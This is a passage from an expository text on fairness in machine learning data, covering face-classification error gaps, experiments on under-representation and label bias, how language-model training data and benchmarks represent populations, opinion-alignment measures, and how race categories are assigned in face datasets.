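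The diversity of a dataset is difficult to measure. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, applied several existing metrics to 108,076 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. They trained models to detect a collapsed lung on the whole collection, on images from one sex only, and on images from only one of the hospital's two scanners. Most of the image metrics, and the one based on patient and scanner details, did little to predict which training set would produce the better model. The exception was a metric that compares the training images with a separate reference set.

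A radiology resident interviewed for the study said that scanners were the main source of diversity in practice, and performance did drop sharply when a model was trained on images from only one scanner. But adding the second scanner led models to learn a shortcut, relying on a clue other than the disease. With five training sets and one interview, the study is too small to rank the metrics with confidence. The exception it found is still to be expected, because a score computed from a dataset alone can't show whether the dataset's variety matches that of the patients the model will be used on.

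## Whether under-representation in data causes unequal performance

A model trained on few examples of a group may never learn the patterns specific to it, so a shortage in the training data is a plausible and common explanation when a model fails that group. A shortage in the test data hides poor performance but doesn't cause it. The best-known study in the field found a shortage of darker-skinned women in test data, but many people cite it as proof of what a shortage in training data does.

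### Gender Shades

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered software that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested whether it worked equally well for everyone. The two existing test sets they examined were poorly suited to this because darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4% of the people in them. So they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which rank high for the share of women in parliament. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers grouped the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

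| System | Error, darker women | Error, darker men | Error, lighter women | Error, lighter men | Error, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The paper calls these rates one minus the positive predictive value, but its figures agree only if each rate is the share of the group that the software misclassified. The set includes about 270 darker-skinned women, so the margin of error on IBM's 34.7% is under six points, and chance can't explain the gaps.

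Photograph quality might have explained the differences in error rates between groups, since the African portraits varied more in pose and resolution. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African portraits, which were of consistent quality. The systems still misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of the darker-skinned women, and no more than 5.7% of any other group.

None of the companies said what data they had trained on, so Buolamwini and Gebru could measure the gap but not observe its cause. They suggested that darker skin might be correlated with facial shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training data.

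In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM (2018) then tested several explanations on a close copy of the parliamentary set. By August 2018 IBM's service classified 82.5% of the darker-skinned women correctly and over 98% of every other group. The researchers digitally lightened the skin of the 212 darker-skinned women and changed nothing else. Depending on the method, this corrected the result for only five or nine of them. Of 33 misclassified women, 29 had short hair, but the gap remained when the researchers cropped the hair out and used classifiers that saw only the face. One of these correctly classified about 66% of the darker-skinned women and 81% of the lighter-skinned ones.

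Finally, they looked for the smallest part of a photograph that was enough for a classifier to label it "female". It usually included the lips, eyes and cheeks, and the lips looked pink or red. They suggested that this could be because celebrities, who fill many training sets, wear more make-up in photographs than most people do. They had to run this test on their own classifier, trained on celebrity photographs, because IBM's service did not expose its inner workings. The idea that make-up misled the commercial systems is therefore still a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents both the make-up explanation and the shortage of darker-skinned people in training data more firmly than the original papers do.

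The make-up explanation is also compatible with under-representation, because a training set with equal numbers of men and women can still contain very few women without make-up. Muthukumar and colleagues themselves concluded that training data should vary by profession, culture and economic status as well as ethnicity.

### Error gaps in face recognition now

Face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person, is a different task from guessing someone's sex. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) treats research on the two tasks as separate, though people often confuse the two when they cite Gender Shades. A recognition system can miss a true match, which might lock a phone's owner out, or produce a false match, which might make an innocent person a suspect.

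The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms from around the world. In 2019 it reported that the gaps between demographic groups were much larger for false matches than for missed matches, and that they appeared in many but not all algorithms. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, September 2026) found that the gaps persisted in the latest results.

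In *Face Recognition* (June 2026), NIST's Patrick Grother gives the example of one algorithm, tested at one fixed threshold on pairs of different men aged 20 to 35. It wrongly matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons. The rate was about one in 1,600 for two men born in Vietnam and about one in 1,550 for two born in Ghana, or 15 times the Polish rate.

All three rates are low for a single comparison, but a search involves many. Suppose the police search 1,000 photographs of young men from one country, none of whom is the man they want. If the comparisons are independent and each has a false match rate *p*, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 4% for the Polish men and 48% for the Ghanaian men. A real search could use a stricter threshold, and some search algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons. Even so, Bot Mutiny's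 *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays a Guardian report that British inspectors found the police algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that they needed further evidence before acting on a match.

Missed matches and false matches probably have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes many missed matches to poor photography, such as under-exposure of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height. False matches occur even between excellent photographs, and NIST lists under-representation in the training data as a possible cause.

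Make-up affects missed matches too. When *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020) excluded photographs with make-up, the similarity scores between two pictures of the same woman rose. In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021), women had fewer missed matches when the men's and women's photographs included equal numbers of faces with make-up, although women in a dataset of Asian celebrities still did worse than men. Make-up does not seem to explain women's false matches, because in the 2020 study, excluding photographs with make-up also raised the similarity scores between pictures of different women.

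General-purpose models also perform unequally across groups. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models that accept text, images and sound. When asked whether two photographs showed the same person, Gemini 2.5 Flash was correct in 80.1% of cases for Asian women and 94.5% for Black women and for white men. Qwen 2.5 Omni guessed age to within five years for 66.7% of people in their thirties but only 8.3% of people aged 70 or over. The gaps were generally larger on tasks involving speech. The study did not vary the training data, so it can't show whether more recordings or photographs of the worst-served groups would have helped.

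### Removing a group from the training data

To isolate the effect of under-representation, a researcher has to change the training data and hold everything else constant. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) does this with seven datasets. Five are tabular, covering income (Adult), employment (Folktables), reoffending (COMPAS), violent crime in American communities (Crime) and German loans (German Credit). The other two contain chest X-rays (NIH) and photographs of skin conditions (Fitzpatrick17k). The researchers deleted 20%, 80% or 100% of a disadvantaged group from the training data but kept the group in the test data to measure how well the models performed on it. The models did not receive the protected attribute as a feature.

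A separate experiment simulated label bias by keeping the whole group and flipping 20%, 80% or 100% of its positive labels to negative. Each version ran ten times. Unlike in the benefits example, a positive label here generally marks something that helps the person, such as a high income, a good credit risk or an illness that needs treatment. The table gives the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's, so 0.10 means the share of positive cases the model finds is ten percentage points lower in the disadvantaged group. The last column shows how well the other features predict group membership, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

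| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Gap, original data | Gap, group deleted | Gap, 20% of positives flipped | Gap, all positives flipped | Strength of proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, unmarried or divorced | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, African Americans | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime, not white | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
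| Folktables, not white | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German Credit, 25 or younger | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

In four of the eight comparisons, deleting the entire group changed the gap by two points or less, and in two others the gap shrank. It widened by a statistically significant amount only for women in Adult and in the NIH X-rays. Even in Adult, the gap stayed at 0.09 when a fifth of the women were kept in the data. The results for tables come from logistic regression, a simple formula, and those for images come from neural networks. Other models and measures of fairness gave broadly similar results.

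A likely reason is that the same facts often predict the outcome in every group. If more education goes with higher income among both men and women, a model can learn this from men alone and apply it to women.

Flipping women's labels widened the gap far more than deleting women from the data did. In Adult, flipping just a fifth of the women's positive labels widened the gap as much as deleting every woman. In the X-ray data, flipping a fifth widened the gap more than deletion did, and flipping all of the women's positive labels raised the gap to 0.48.

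### Why extra data can do harm

Suppose 60% of the men and 60% of the women with a certain work record are good at a job, but prejudiced assessors wrongly record a fifth of the good women as bad at it, so only 48% of the women are labelled good. A model recommends anyone it estimates has more than a 50% chance of being good at the job. If it can infer sex from the other features, it learns the 48% figure and recommends none of the women with that record. A model trained only on men's records would not learn the assessors' prejudice. It would estimate 60% for the women too and recommend them all.

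Without proxies, the model can't tell the two groups apart. If the groups are equally large, it learns an average of 54% and still recommends everyone. But if the assessors marked down four-fifths of the good women, the women's recorded rate would be 12% and the average 36%, and the model would recommend nobody. The gap in recommendation rates between men and women would be zero, but good candidates of both sexes would be passed over.

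Ceccon and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real datasets, where the gap grew most when proxies were strong. In Folktables, where proxies were weak, the gap was small, but flipping labels still harmed both groups by lowering their true positive rates. When the researchers removed the features most closely tied to sex from Adult, flipping labels widened the gap less.

Ceccon and colleagues also combined the two experiments to see whether a group with 20% of its positive labels flipped would be better off left out of the training data. In six of eight comparisons the gap was smaller without the group, but the difference was more than twice its standard deviation only for marital status in Adult. The experiment shows that including badly labelled people does not always help them, but it is weak evidence for leaving them out. The researchers urge readers not to use the results as an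 excuse to neglect inclusion. If good data on a disadvantaged group are scarce, they recommend using those data first to test the model.

For developers who have only their own dataset, they propose a "data bias profile" with three measures: the difference in group sizes, the difference in how well a model separates positive from negative cases in each group, and the strength of proxies. The separation measure is meant to detect label bias. When they flipped labels, it rose in nearly every dataset, though barely in COMPAS. It can't distinguish false labels from a real difference between groups, and they set no threshold for how much bias is too much.

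### When more data helps

The deletion experiment only made groups smaller. Its starting point, which Ceccon and colleagues call "no underrepresentation", was each original dataset, where the disadvantaged group made up between 11% and 52% of the people. Dark-skinned patients were 14% of Fitzpatrick17k. Deleting them widened the gap from 0.09 to 0.11, but the experiment did not test whether raising their share to half would have closed it.

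The evidence is limited in other ways too. Most of the datasets are tables, several are old (Adult comes from the 1994 US census), and the models are simple. The researchers also simulated label bias by flipping labels without regard to a person's other features, while real assessors may misjudge some kinds of people within a group more than others.

Even so, data from the group helped in some cases in the experiment. Training on women's X-rays as well as men's cut the gap from 0.06 to 0.01. Leaving out the women's X-rays also removed nearly half of the training images, and the true positive rate fell slightly for men too. In the Californian income study described earlier, changing the mix of people in the training data also narrowed a gap between groups.

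Whether more data from a group will help depends partly on whether the group differs from others in ways that matter for the task. Telling two Ghanaian men apart depends on facial features that vary among Ghanaian men, and a model trained mostly on European faces may not have learned them. That would fit NIST's false match rates, though NIST does not claim to have established the cause. Predicting employment from age and education may require much less group-specific information.

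Label quality also matters, as does the number of examples a model already has, as with the women in Adult, because the first few examples can improve performance much more than the rest. A developer can check whether more data would help by training the model on increasing numbers of people from the group and measuring its performance on separate, carefully labelled cases. Collecting more data is likely to help if performance is still improving when the data run out, but if it has levelled off, the problem probably has another cause.

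### The datasets behind fairness research

Adult, COMPAS and German Credit have also dominated tests of fairness methods, which are meant to narrow gaps by altering the data, the training or the final decisions. Simson, Fabris and colleagues point out in *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) that these datasets have known flaws, including contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and serious coding mistakes. A method that does well on them may do badly elsewhere.

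Their alternative, FairGround, is a collection of 44 datasets with software that prepares them all in a documented way. Simson and colleagues combined the datasets with different protected attributes to make 136 scenarios. In each scenario, they ran seven fairness methods and an untreated model five times each, producing 5,440 models. Many of the methods changed the scores by no more than 0.01. Some tended to rank higher, but the rankings varied across scenarios and no method was consistently best.

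The researchers then tried to predict from a dataset's properties how much each method would change the gap in error rates. For every method, it mattered how well the other features predicted the protected attribute, which agrees with Ceccon and colleagues' finding about proxies. The two results are not fully independent, because Alessandro Fabris worked on both studies and both used the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets.

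FairGround makes it harder to mistake a quirk of one dataset for a general result, and researchers could use it to repeat the deletion experiment on many more groups. Those experiments would not settle the question for faces, speech or medical images, because all 44 of FairGround's datasets are tables. Nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States, and a version limited to one per country has only ten datasets.

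## Which populations language models and their tests represent

Most datasets used in fairness research are tables with a row for each person. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn mainly from web text, which isn't organized by person and seldom records who wrote it. Nobody draws a sample of people, so the populations that a model and its tests represent depend on who writes on the web, how developers filter the text, how raters judge the model's answers, and how researchers write the tests.

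### From the web to the finished model

English speakers made up 25.9% of internet users in March 2020 and Chinese speakers 19.4%, according to Internet World Stats' *Internet World Users by Language* (2020). The Internet Society's *What are the most used languages on the Internet?* includes an undated count in which 55.0% of websites are in English and 1.4% in Chinese. A huge platform and a personal page each count as one website, so the website count doesn't measure each language's share of the text, but the figures suggest that speakers of the two languages don't contribute equally.

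Developers then discard most of what they collect. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) imitated the filters behind RefinedWeb, a public training dataset, and had 13% of the text left. Much of the web is advertising and junk, so that figure doesn't show whose writing was lost. One common kind of filter scores a page by how closely its language resembles a reference collection such as Wikipedia, and drops pages with low scores. A well-informed page can therefore score lower than an uninformative one if its style is unusual. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) linked a widely used filter to a preference for text by "a narrow, powerful sector of society". According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), filters of this kind tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

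Other filters remove offensive text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four of them on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that check the inputs and outputs of a chatbot in use. For five of the seven systems, the table gives the share of sentences each one flagged, counting only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged.

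| System | Sentences mentioning cisgender people | Sentences mentioning transgender people |
|---|---|---|
| Filter: list of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Filter: list of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Guardrail: Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| Guardrail: MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Guardrail: Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The comparison starts from text that was already suspect, so it doesn't show what share of all mentions a filter would delete. The list of sexual words also flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, while a filter trained to detect toxic language flagged 8.1%. A word list ignores context, so nearly all of those sentences must have contained a listed word, whatever they were about.

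Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged. One of the flagged sentences described a drag queen in a story as a stand-in for the late activist Sylvia Rivera. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so 88.5% is not an estimate for the whole web. The study also covers which groups a text mentions, not who wrote it. A transgender author's writing about gardening might pass every filter, and some of the deleted text about transgender people may be hostile to them.

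After training a language model on text, developers usually refine it with human feedback. People compare answers, and the developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. This feedback can come from very few people. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) lists an early public collection from the AI company Anthropic with 338,704 conversations in one language from 143 users, or about 2,400 each. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, had 13,500 users and 35 languages but only 66,497 conversations.

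*compar:IA* (2026) reports that such data are still scarce and mostly unpublished for many languages other than English. It describes a rating website that the French government built in response. By February 2026 the site had collected 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its data were in French. The site helps narrow the language gap, but its voters are still people who chose to visit a government website about AI.

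### Who writes the tests

Developers and buyers judge models by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. Counting each dataset once for every language it covers, they found that 56% of the instances were translations from English, 36% were originally written in the language, and 8% were partial adaptations. A translated question usually keeps its original subject, so a model can do well in Swahili on questions that Swahili speakers would be unlikely to ask. Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest share of original material because of projects that wrote datasets for African languages from scratch.

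Coverage is also uneven. The ten languages with the most digital resources typically had tests in 14 kinds of task, while 160 low-resource languages had tests in one to three, often translation or classifying short texts. There were almost no safety or toxicity tests for these low-resource languages. Many languages appear in only one dataset. The audit gives their share as 36% or 37%, but its count of 48 out of 219 is 22%. Researchers wrote most of the datasets, and only eight of the 51 benchmarks included any information on the annotators' backgrounds.

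Tests in English also tend to use American conventions. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) searched 11 text benchmarks for spellings, dates, times and units that differ between countries. American forms made up between 62.4% and 94.4% of the matches, though in one benchmark only 6% of the questions contained any match. These conventions can affect scores. On a reading test called DROP, the official exact-match scorer gave a set of correct answers full marks, but the score fell to 33.3% when the researchers rewrote the same answers with another valid spelling, date or time format. The sample was small, and the 95% interval for the decrease runs from 36 to 92 percentage points. Nayeem and Rafiei also examined five image collections. All 16 resources came with some account of where the content originated, but none specified in a checkable way which users the scores were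 meant to inform.

Counting countries can make a test look more varied than it is. SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual knowledge, has 4,326 questions, of which 362 concern the Global South. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) found that 117 of these ask when a Colombian municipality was founded, and traced them to a single contributor. Excluding all questions about Colombia reduces the Global South's share from 8.4% to 5.4%.

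The same audit examined Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The votes produce a widely followed ranking of models. In a sample of 600 conversations, 76.3% were in English, while English speakers make up an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Zahra and colleagues conclude that the ranking reflects the preferences of English-speaking early adopters.

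The gap is far too large to be chance, but both figures are old. The conversations come from the dataset that Zheng and colleagues collected between April and August 2023. It contains no votes and includes chats with a single model, in which users had nothing to compare. The audit credits the 25.9% to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, but the figure matches the 2020 estimate from Internet World Stats. Newer data existed, as LMArena (2025), the site's name at the time, released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. In *Search Arena* (2025), a related collection for chatbots that search the web, 56.4% of prompts were in English, 11.4% in Russian and 6.8% in Chinese, and 18.7% of users were in the United States. *Search Arena* and the 2023 dataset cover different services, so the lower English share may not be a trend.

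Language is a weak guide to who the users are. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that people in Asia, Oceania and Africa prompted a chatbot in English more often than estimates of English competence there would predict. An English prompt may come from Nairobi or Manila, but its author is probably someone who writes English comfortably. The sample could therefore still be badly skewed, more by education than by country.

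### Comparing a model's answers with a survey

Researchers can compare a model's answers with people's opinions instead of tracing whose data went into the model. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) established the usual method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls to nine models and recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer. Opinion questions have no correct answers, so the error rates used in most formal fairness criteria don't apply. The researchers instead measured the distance between each model's distribution of answers and the public's.

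Take a question with *N* answers in order, from "a great deal" to "not at all". Let *S*ₖ be the share of respondents who chose one of the first *k* answers, and *M*ₖ the probability that the model gives to those same answers. Then

alignment = 1 − (|*M*₁ − *S*₁| + |*M*₂ − *S*₂| + … + |*M*ₙ₋₁ − *S*ₙ₋₁|) / (*N* − 1),

where the sum stops at the last answer but one. The final score is the average over all questions. Suppose respondents split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four answers, and the model splits 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%. The running totals differ by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.6, so the alignment is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8. The measure takes account of order. If every respondent answers "a great deal", a model that always gives the next answer down scores 0.67 and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

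On most topics, the models of 2023 agreed with the American public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. Refinement with human feedback moved the models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people, relative to other groups. OpenAI's davinci, which lacked that refinement, scored 0.772 for agreement with very conservative Americans and 0.768 with very liberal ones. The refined text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 and 0.711, so agreement was lower with both groups, especially conservatives. On some questions the refined model assigned nearly all its probability to one answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group made its answers only modestly more like that group's.

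All nine models are long out of date. Their scores also show that a model can be badly wrong about a population and still score above 0.7 on this measure.

### Matching the average and matching the spread

A model can match a population as a whole perfectly and still be wrong about every group in it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an invented example in which two equal-sized groups choose between A and B.

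| | First group choosing A | Second group choosing A | Everyone choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model | 20% | 80% | 50% |

A model can also match a group's average answer while misrepresenting its members. If half of them answer 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 and half answer 8, a model that answers 5 for every member gets the average right but no individual answer right.

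da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, built a measure to catch the first kind of failure. They used four questions from the World Values Survey, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. They divided respondents in five countries into up to 687 groups by traits such as age, sex and education, and asked models to answer as a member of each. The measure has three parts:

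- Accuracy is one minus the average distance between the model's answers and the survey's for each group.
- Adaptability compares the typical distance between two groups in the model's answers with the same distance in the survey. Halving the real differences and doubling them are equally bad.
- Structure is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, which is high if the same pairs of groups are far apart in both. Negative values count as zero.

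The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three part scores, so a zero in any part makes the overall score zero.

Across 164 combinations of model version, question and way of obtaining the answer, median accuracy was 0.83 and median structure was 0.06. Giving every group the average answer across all groups in the survey was at least as accurate in 157 of the 164 cases, so even the models' accuracy owed little to knowledge of the groups. Most models made the groups too similar. Some exaggerated the differences, but usually between the wrong groups.

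Further training on survey answers from Germany or Mexico did not raise the overall score on average. The version trained on Mexican answers moved 0.038 closer to the average Mexican answer, but its overall score within Mexico fell by 0.010. A developer who checked only the average answer would have reported an improvement. Most of the models were fairly small and had public weights, and one commercial model, GPT-5.6 Terra, accounted for only four of the combinations.

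Some researchers hope to replace survey respondents with models, a practice called silicon sampling. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Chuyao Wang (2026) tested this on 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. Wang gave two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions of 685 real respondents per country and had them answer for each respondent. The results below are for Qwen, which did better.

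For each question, Chuyao Wang correlated the countries' simulated averages with their real ones. With only age and sex in the description, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the name alone did just as well. A full description with 20 facts, including income and political leaning, gave 0.44. Within a country, the correlation between a simulated answer and the real person's answer was about 0.03, while an ordinary regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21. The simulated answers varied only about 60% as much as the real ones. Wang concludes that the model applies one assumption to everyone in a country, which could come from survey reports, online discussion or national stereotypes.

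On 11 questions the model ranked the countries backwards. The correlation was lowest, at −0.82, for the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. The main cause was the answer format rather than ignorance of which countries are tolerant. Ten of the 11 questions used scales on which a higher number meant less of the thing in question, and the prompt gave only the numbers. In another experiment, naming the two ends of the scale in words largely removed the reversal. An auditor who tried only one format could have mistaken the model's misreading of the scale for prejudice.

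Averaging the real survey results of neighbouring countries ranked the countries about as well as the model did and estimated their levels with less than a third of the model's error. That method requires survey data from the neighbours, so it can't be used where no surveys exist. Larger models may also do better than these two. But the results don't support using such simulations to learn how people within a country differ.

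### Asking a model to speak for a group

Multiple-choice answers can't show whether a model sounds like the people it imitates. For *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected free-text answers from 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers then told four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to answer from the perspective of each identity, and measured whether the models' answers were more like those of group members or those of imitators.

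For some groups, the models' answers resembled those of the outsiders more than those of the group's members. When the models were asked what life in America is like for a member of the group, this was true in 23 of 24 comparisons (four models on six measures of similarity) for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the pattern persisted for the last two groups but mostly disappeared for white people. For example, when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The pattern did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic.

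Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that authors rarely state their identity in text, so a phrase such as "a blind person" is at least as likely to come from somebody writing about blind people as from a blind author. A first name carries more information about the author. Prompting with a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man" generally made the answers more similar to what Black participants had written, though differences remained.

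The models' answers within each group also varied less than people's did, on every question and almost every measure. In 100 answers, the GPT models typically used three of five possible positions. Non-binary participants described using different pronouns and disagreeing about who counts as non-binary, while the models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, made the answers nonsensical before they became as varied as people's.

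Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to training that favours the likeliest text, but this explanation is incomplete. The standard training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. On average, it is lowest when the model reproduces the variety in its training text. If 70% of texts continue one way and 30% another, the average loss is 0.61 when the model's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.76 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. All four models were trained further after this stage, which may have caused much of the narrowing. The cause matters because developers can change the later training more easily than they can find out who wrote the text on the web. Neither step would include the 37% of the world's population who, by the figure Wang and colleagues cite, have never used the internet.

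### Whether a model should mirror a population

Whether a model ought to match public opinion is disputed, though these comparisons treat distance from it as a shortcoming. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims that researchers often conflate. Suppose 50% of residents want to extend a city's car-free streets, 30% want to extend them with exemptions, and 20% want to leave them alone. Under distributional pluralism, a model would give the three answers in those proportions. Under Overton pluralism, it would set out every position that has real support. Under steerable pluralism, it would follow whatever perspective it was given, such as putting people with limited mobility first. The first two aims correspond to the miniature and to coverage, two of the older meanings of a representative sample.

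*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) argues for the first aim because the useful target is often the population's distribution of opinion rather than a single representative answer. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes two objections. First, a population can be wrong, and a model with access to the evidence should not give a flat Earth a 10% probability just because 10% of people believe in it. Second, even where every opinion is legitimate, a user who receives one answer drawn from the distribution sees no sign of the others. Santurkar and colleagues had already warned against treating their measure as a goal, since matching some groups would mean matching racist views, and no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

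Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify what the model is being used for. A simulated survey about adoption by same-sex couples has to include people who oppose it, or it will give a false picture of the country. But if a tenth of the public thinks some ethnic group is inferior, that is no reason for an assistant answering questions to tell a tenth of its users so.

The hard cases are questions that evidence can't settle, such as the one about car-free streets. Matching each view's share of the population would leave a small minority's view almost unheard, so covering the range of views is the more attractive aim. But someone then has to decide which views are defensible enough to include, and a majority may consider its own prejudice defensible. Wu and Bodhwani would have people elicit or validate the range of views, which leaves the decision to whoever chooses those people. There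 is little research to guide that choice. Of the 29 works that met their review's criteria for a stated aim and a real human reference group, four tested coverage of views, all for a whole population rather than a subgroup.

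## Race and gender as data fields

Comparing error rates between groups requires a column recording each person's group. Someone has to decide which values the column can take, and someone has to fill it in. Sociologists have long studied how institutions make such decisions. Philosophers disagree about whether a single column can represent race or sex separately from the rest of a person's life.

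### How institutions make categories

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star describe how South Africa classified people under apartheid. From 1950 the law required officials to record a race for every resident, and the entry governed where people could live and whom they could marry. Officials often judged by appearance and reputation, and sometimes assigned members of the same family to different races. The categories had no sound scientific basis, but they shaped people's lives because so many institutions used the same register.

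People also react to being classified. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect, and one of his well-known examples is multiple personality. As the diagnosis spread in the United States, patients showed more of the symptoms doctors expected, and doctors revised the description in turn. A category of people can therefore change while its name stays the same.

Official racial categories change over time and differ between countries. The US census first let people choose more than one race in 2000, so a rise in the recorded number of multiracial Americans around that date partly reflects the new form. A person who counts as Black in the United States may not count as Black in Brazil.

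### Guessing race from a photograph

Face datasets inherit these choices. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) studied four datasets that researchers use to test whether face software is fair: FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW. All four sort people into Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, a scheme based partly on the US census and partly on which groups look distinct. The scheme has no category for multiracial people or indigenous Americans. In such datasets, annotators usually assign race by looking at the picture, without asking the person in it.

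To test whether the four datasets apply these words in the same way, Khan and Fu trained one classifier on each and had all four label the same faces. The classifier trained on BFW matched BFW's own labels for 90.3% of the faces held back for testing, but FairFace's labels for only 64.1%. The one trained on FairFace matched between 77.9% and 87.0% of the labels in the other three datasets. The datasets evidently share some basic labeling rules but differ on borderline cases.

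They then measured how far the four classifiers agreed with each other, using a score called Fleiss's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Averaged over the datasets, agreement was highest for faces labelled Black (0.78) and East Asian (0.73), and lower for South Asian (0.65) and White (0.62). Khan and Fu suspected that the datasets agreed about Black faces because they all contained a narrow range of Black people. To check, they collected photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, two groups from each broad region.

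| Ethnic group | Photographs | Agreement between classifiers (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

In every region, the classifiers agreed much more about one group than about the other. Most African Americans have ancestors from West or Central Africa, so a dataset built largely from American photographs may contain few faces like those of Ethiopians. Even a dataset with equal numbers of people in each racial category can therefore leave out entire ethnic groups.

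The samples are tiny, and Khan and Fu picked the photographs by hand, but differences as large as that between Koreans and Filipinos are hard to attribute to chance. They also claim that the datasets' rules conflict, but the evidence for this is weaker. They split each dataset into thirds, trained a classifier on each third, and found that classifiers trained on the same dataset usually agreed more than classifiers trained on different datasets. The difference was small. On faces from FairFace, agreement was 0.60 within datasets and 0.55 between them. Random thirds of one dataset also contain the same kinds of people and photographs, so classifiers trained on them would tend to agree more even if all annotators followed the same rules.

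### ImageNet's categories of people

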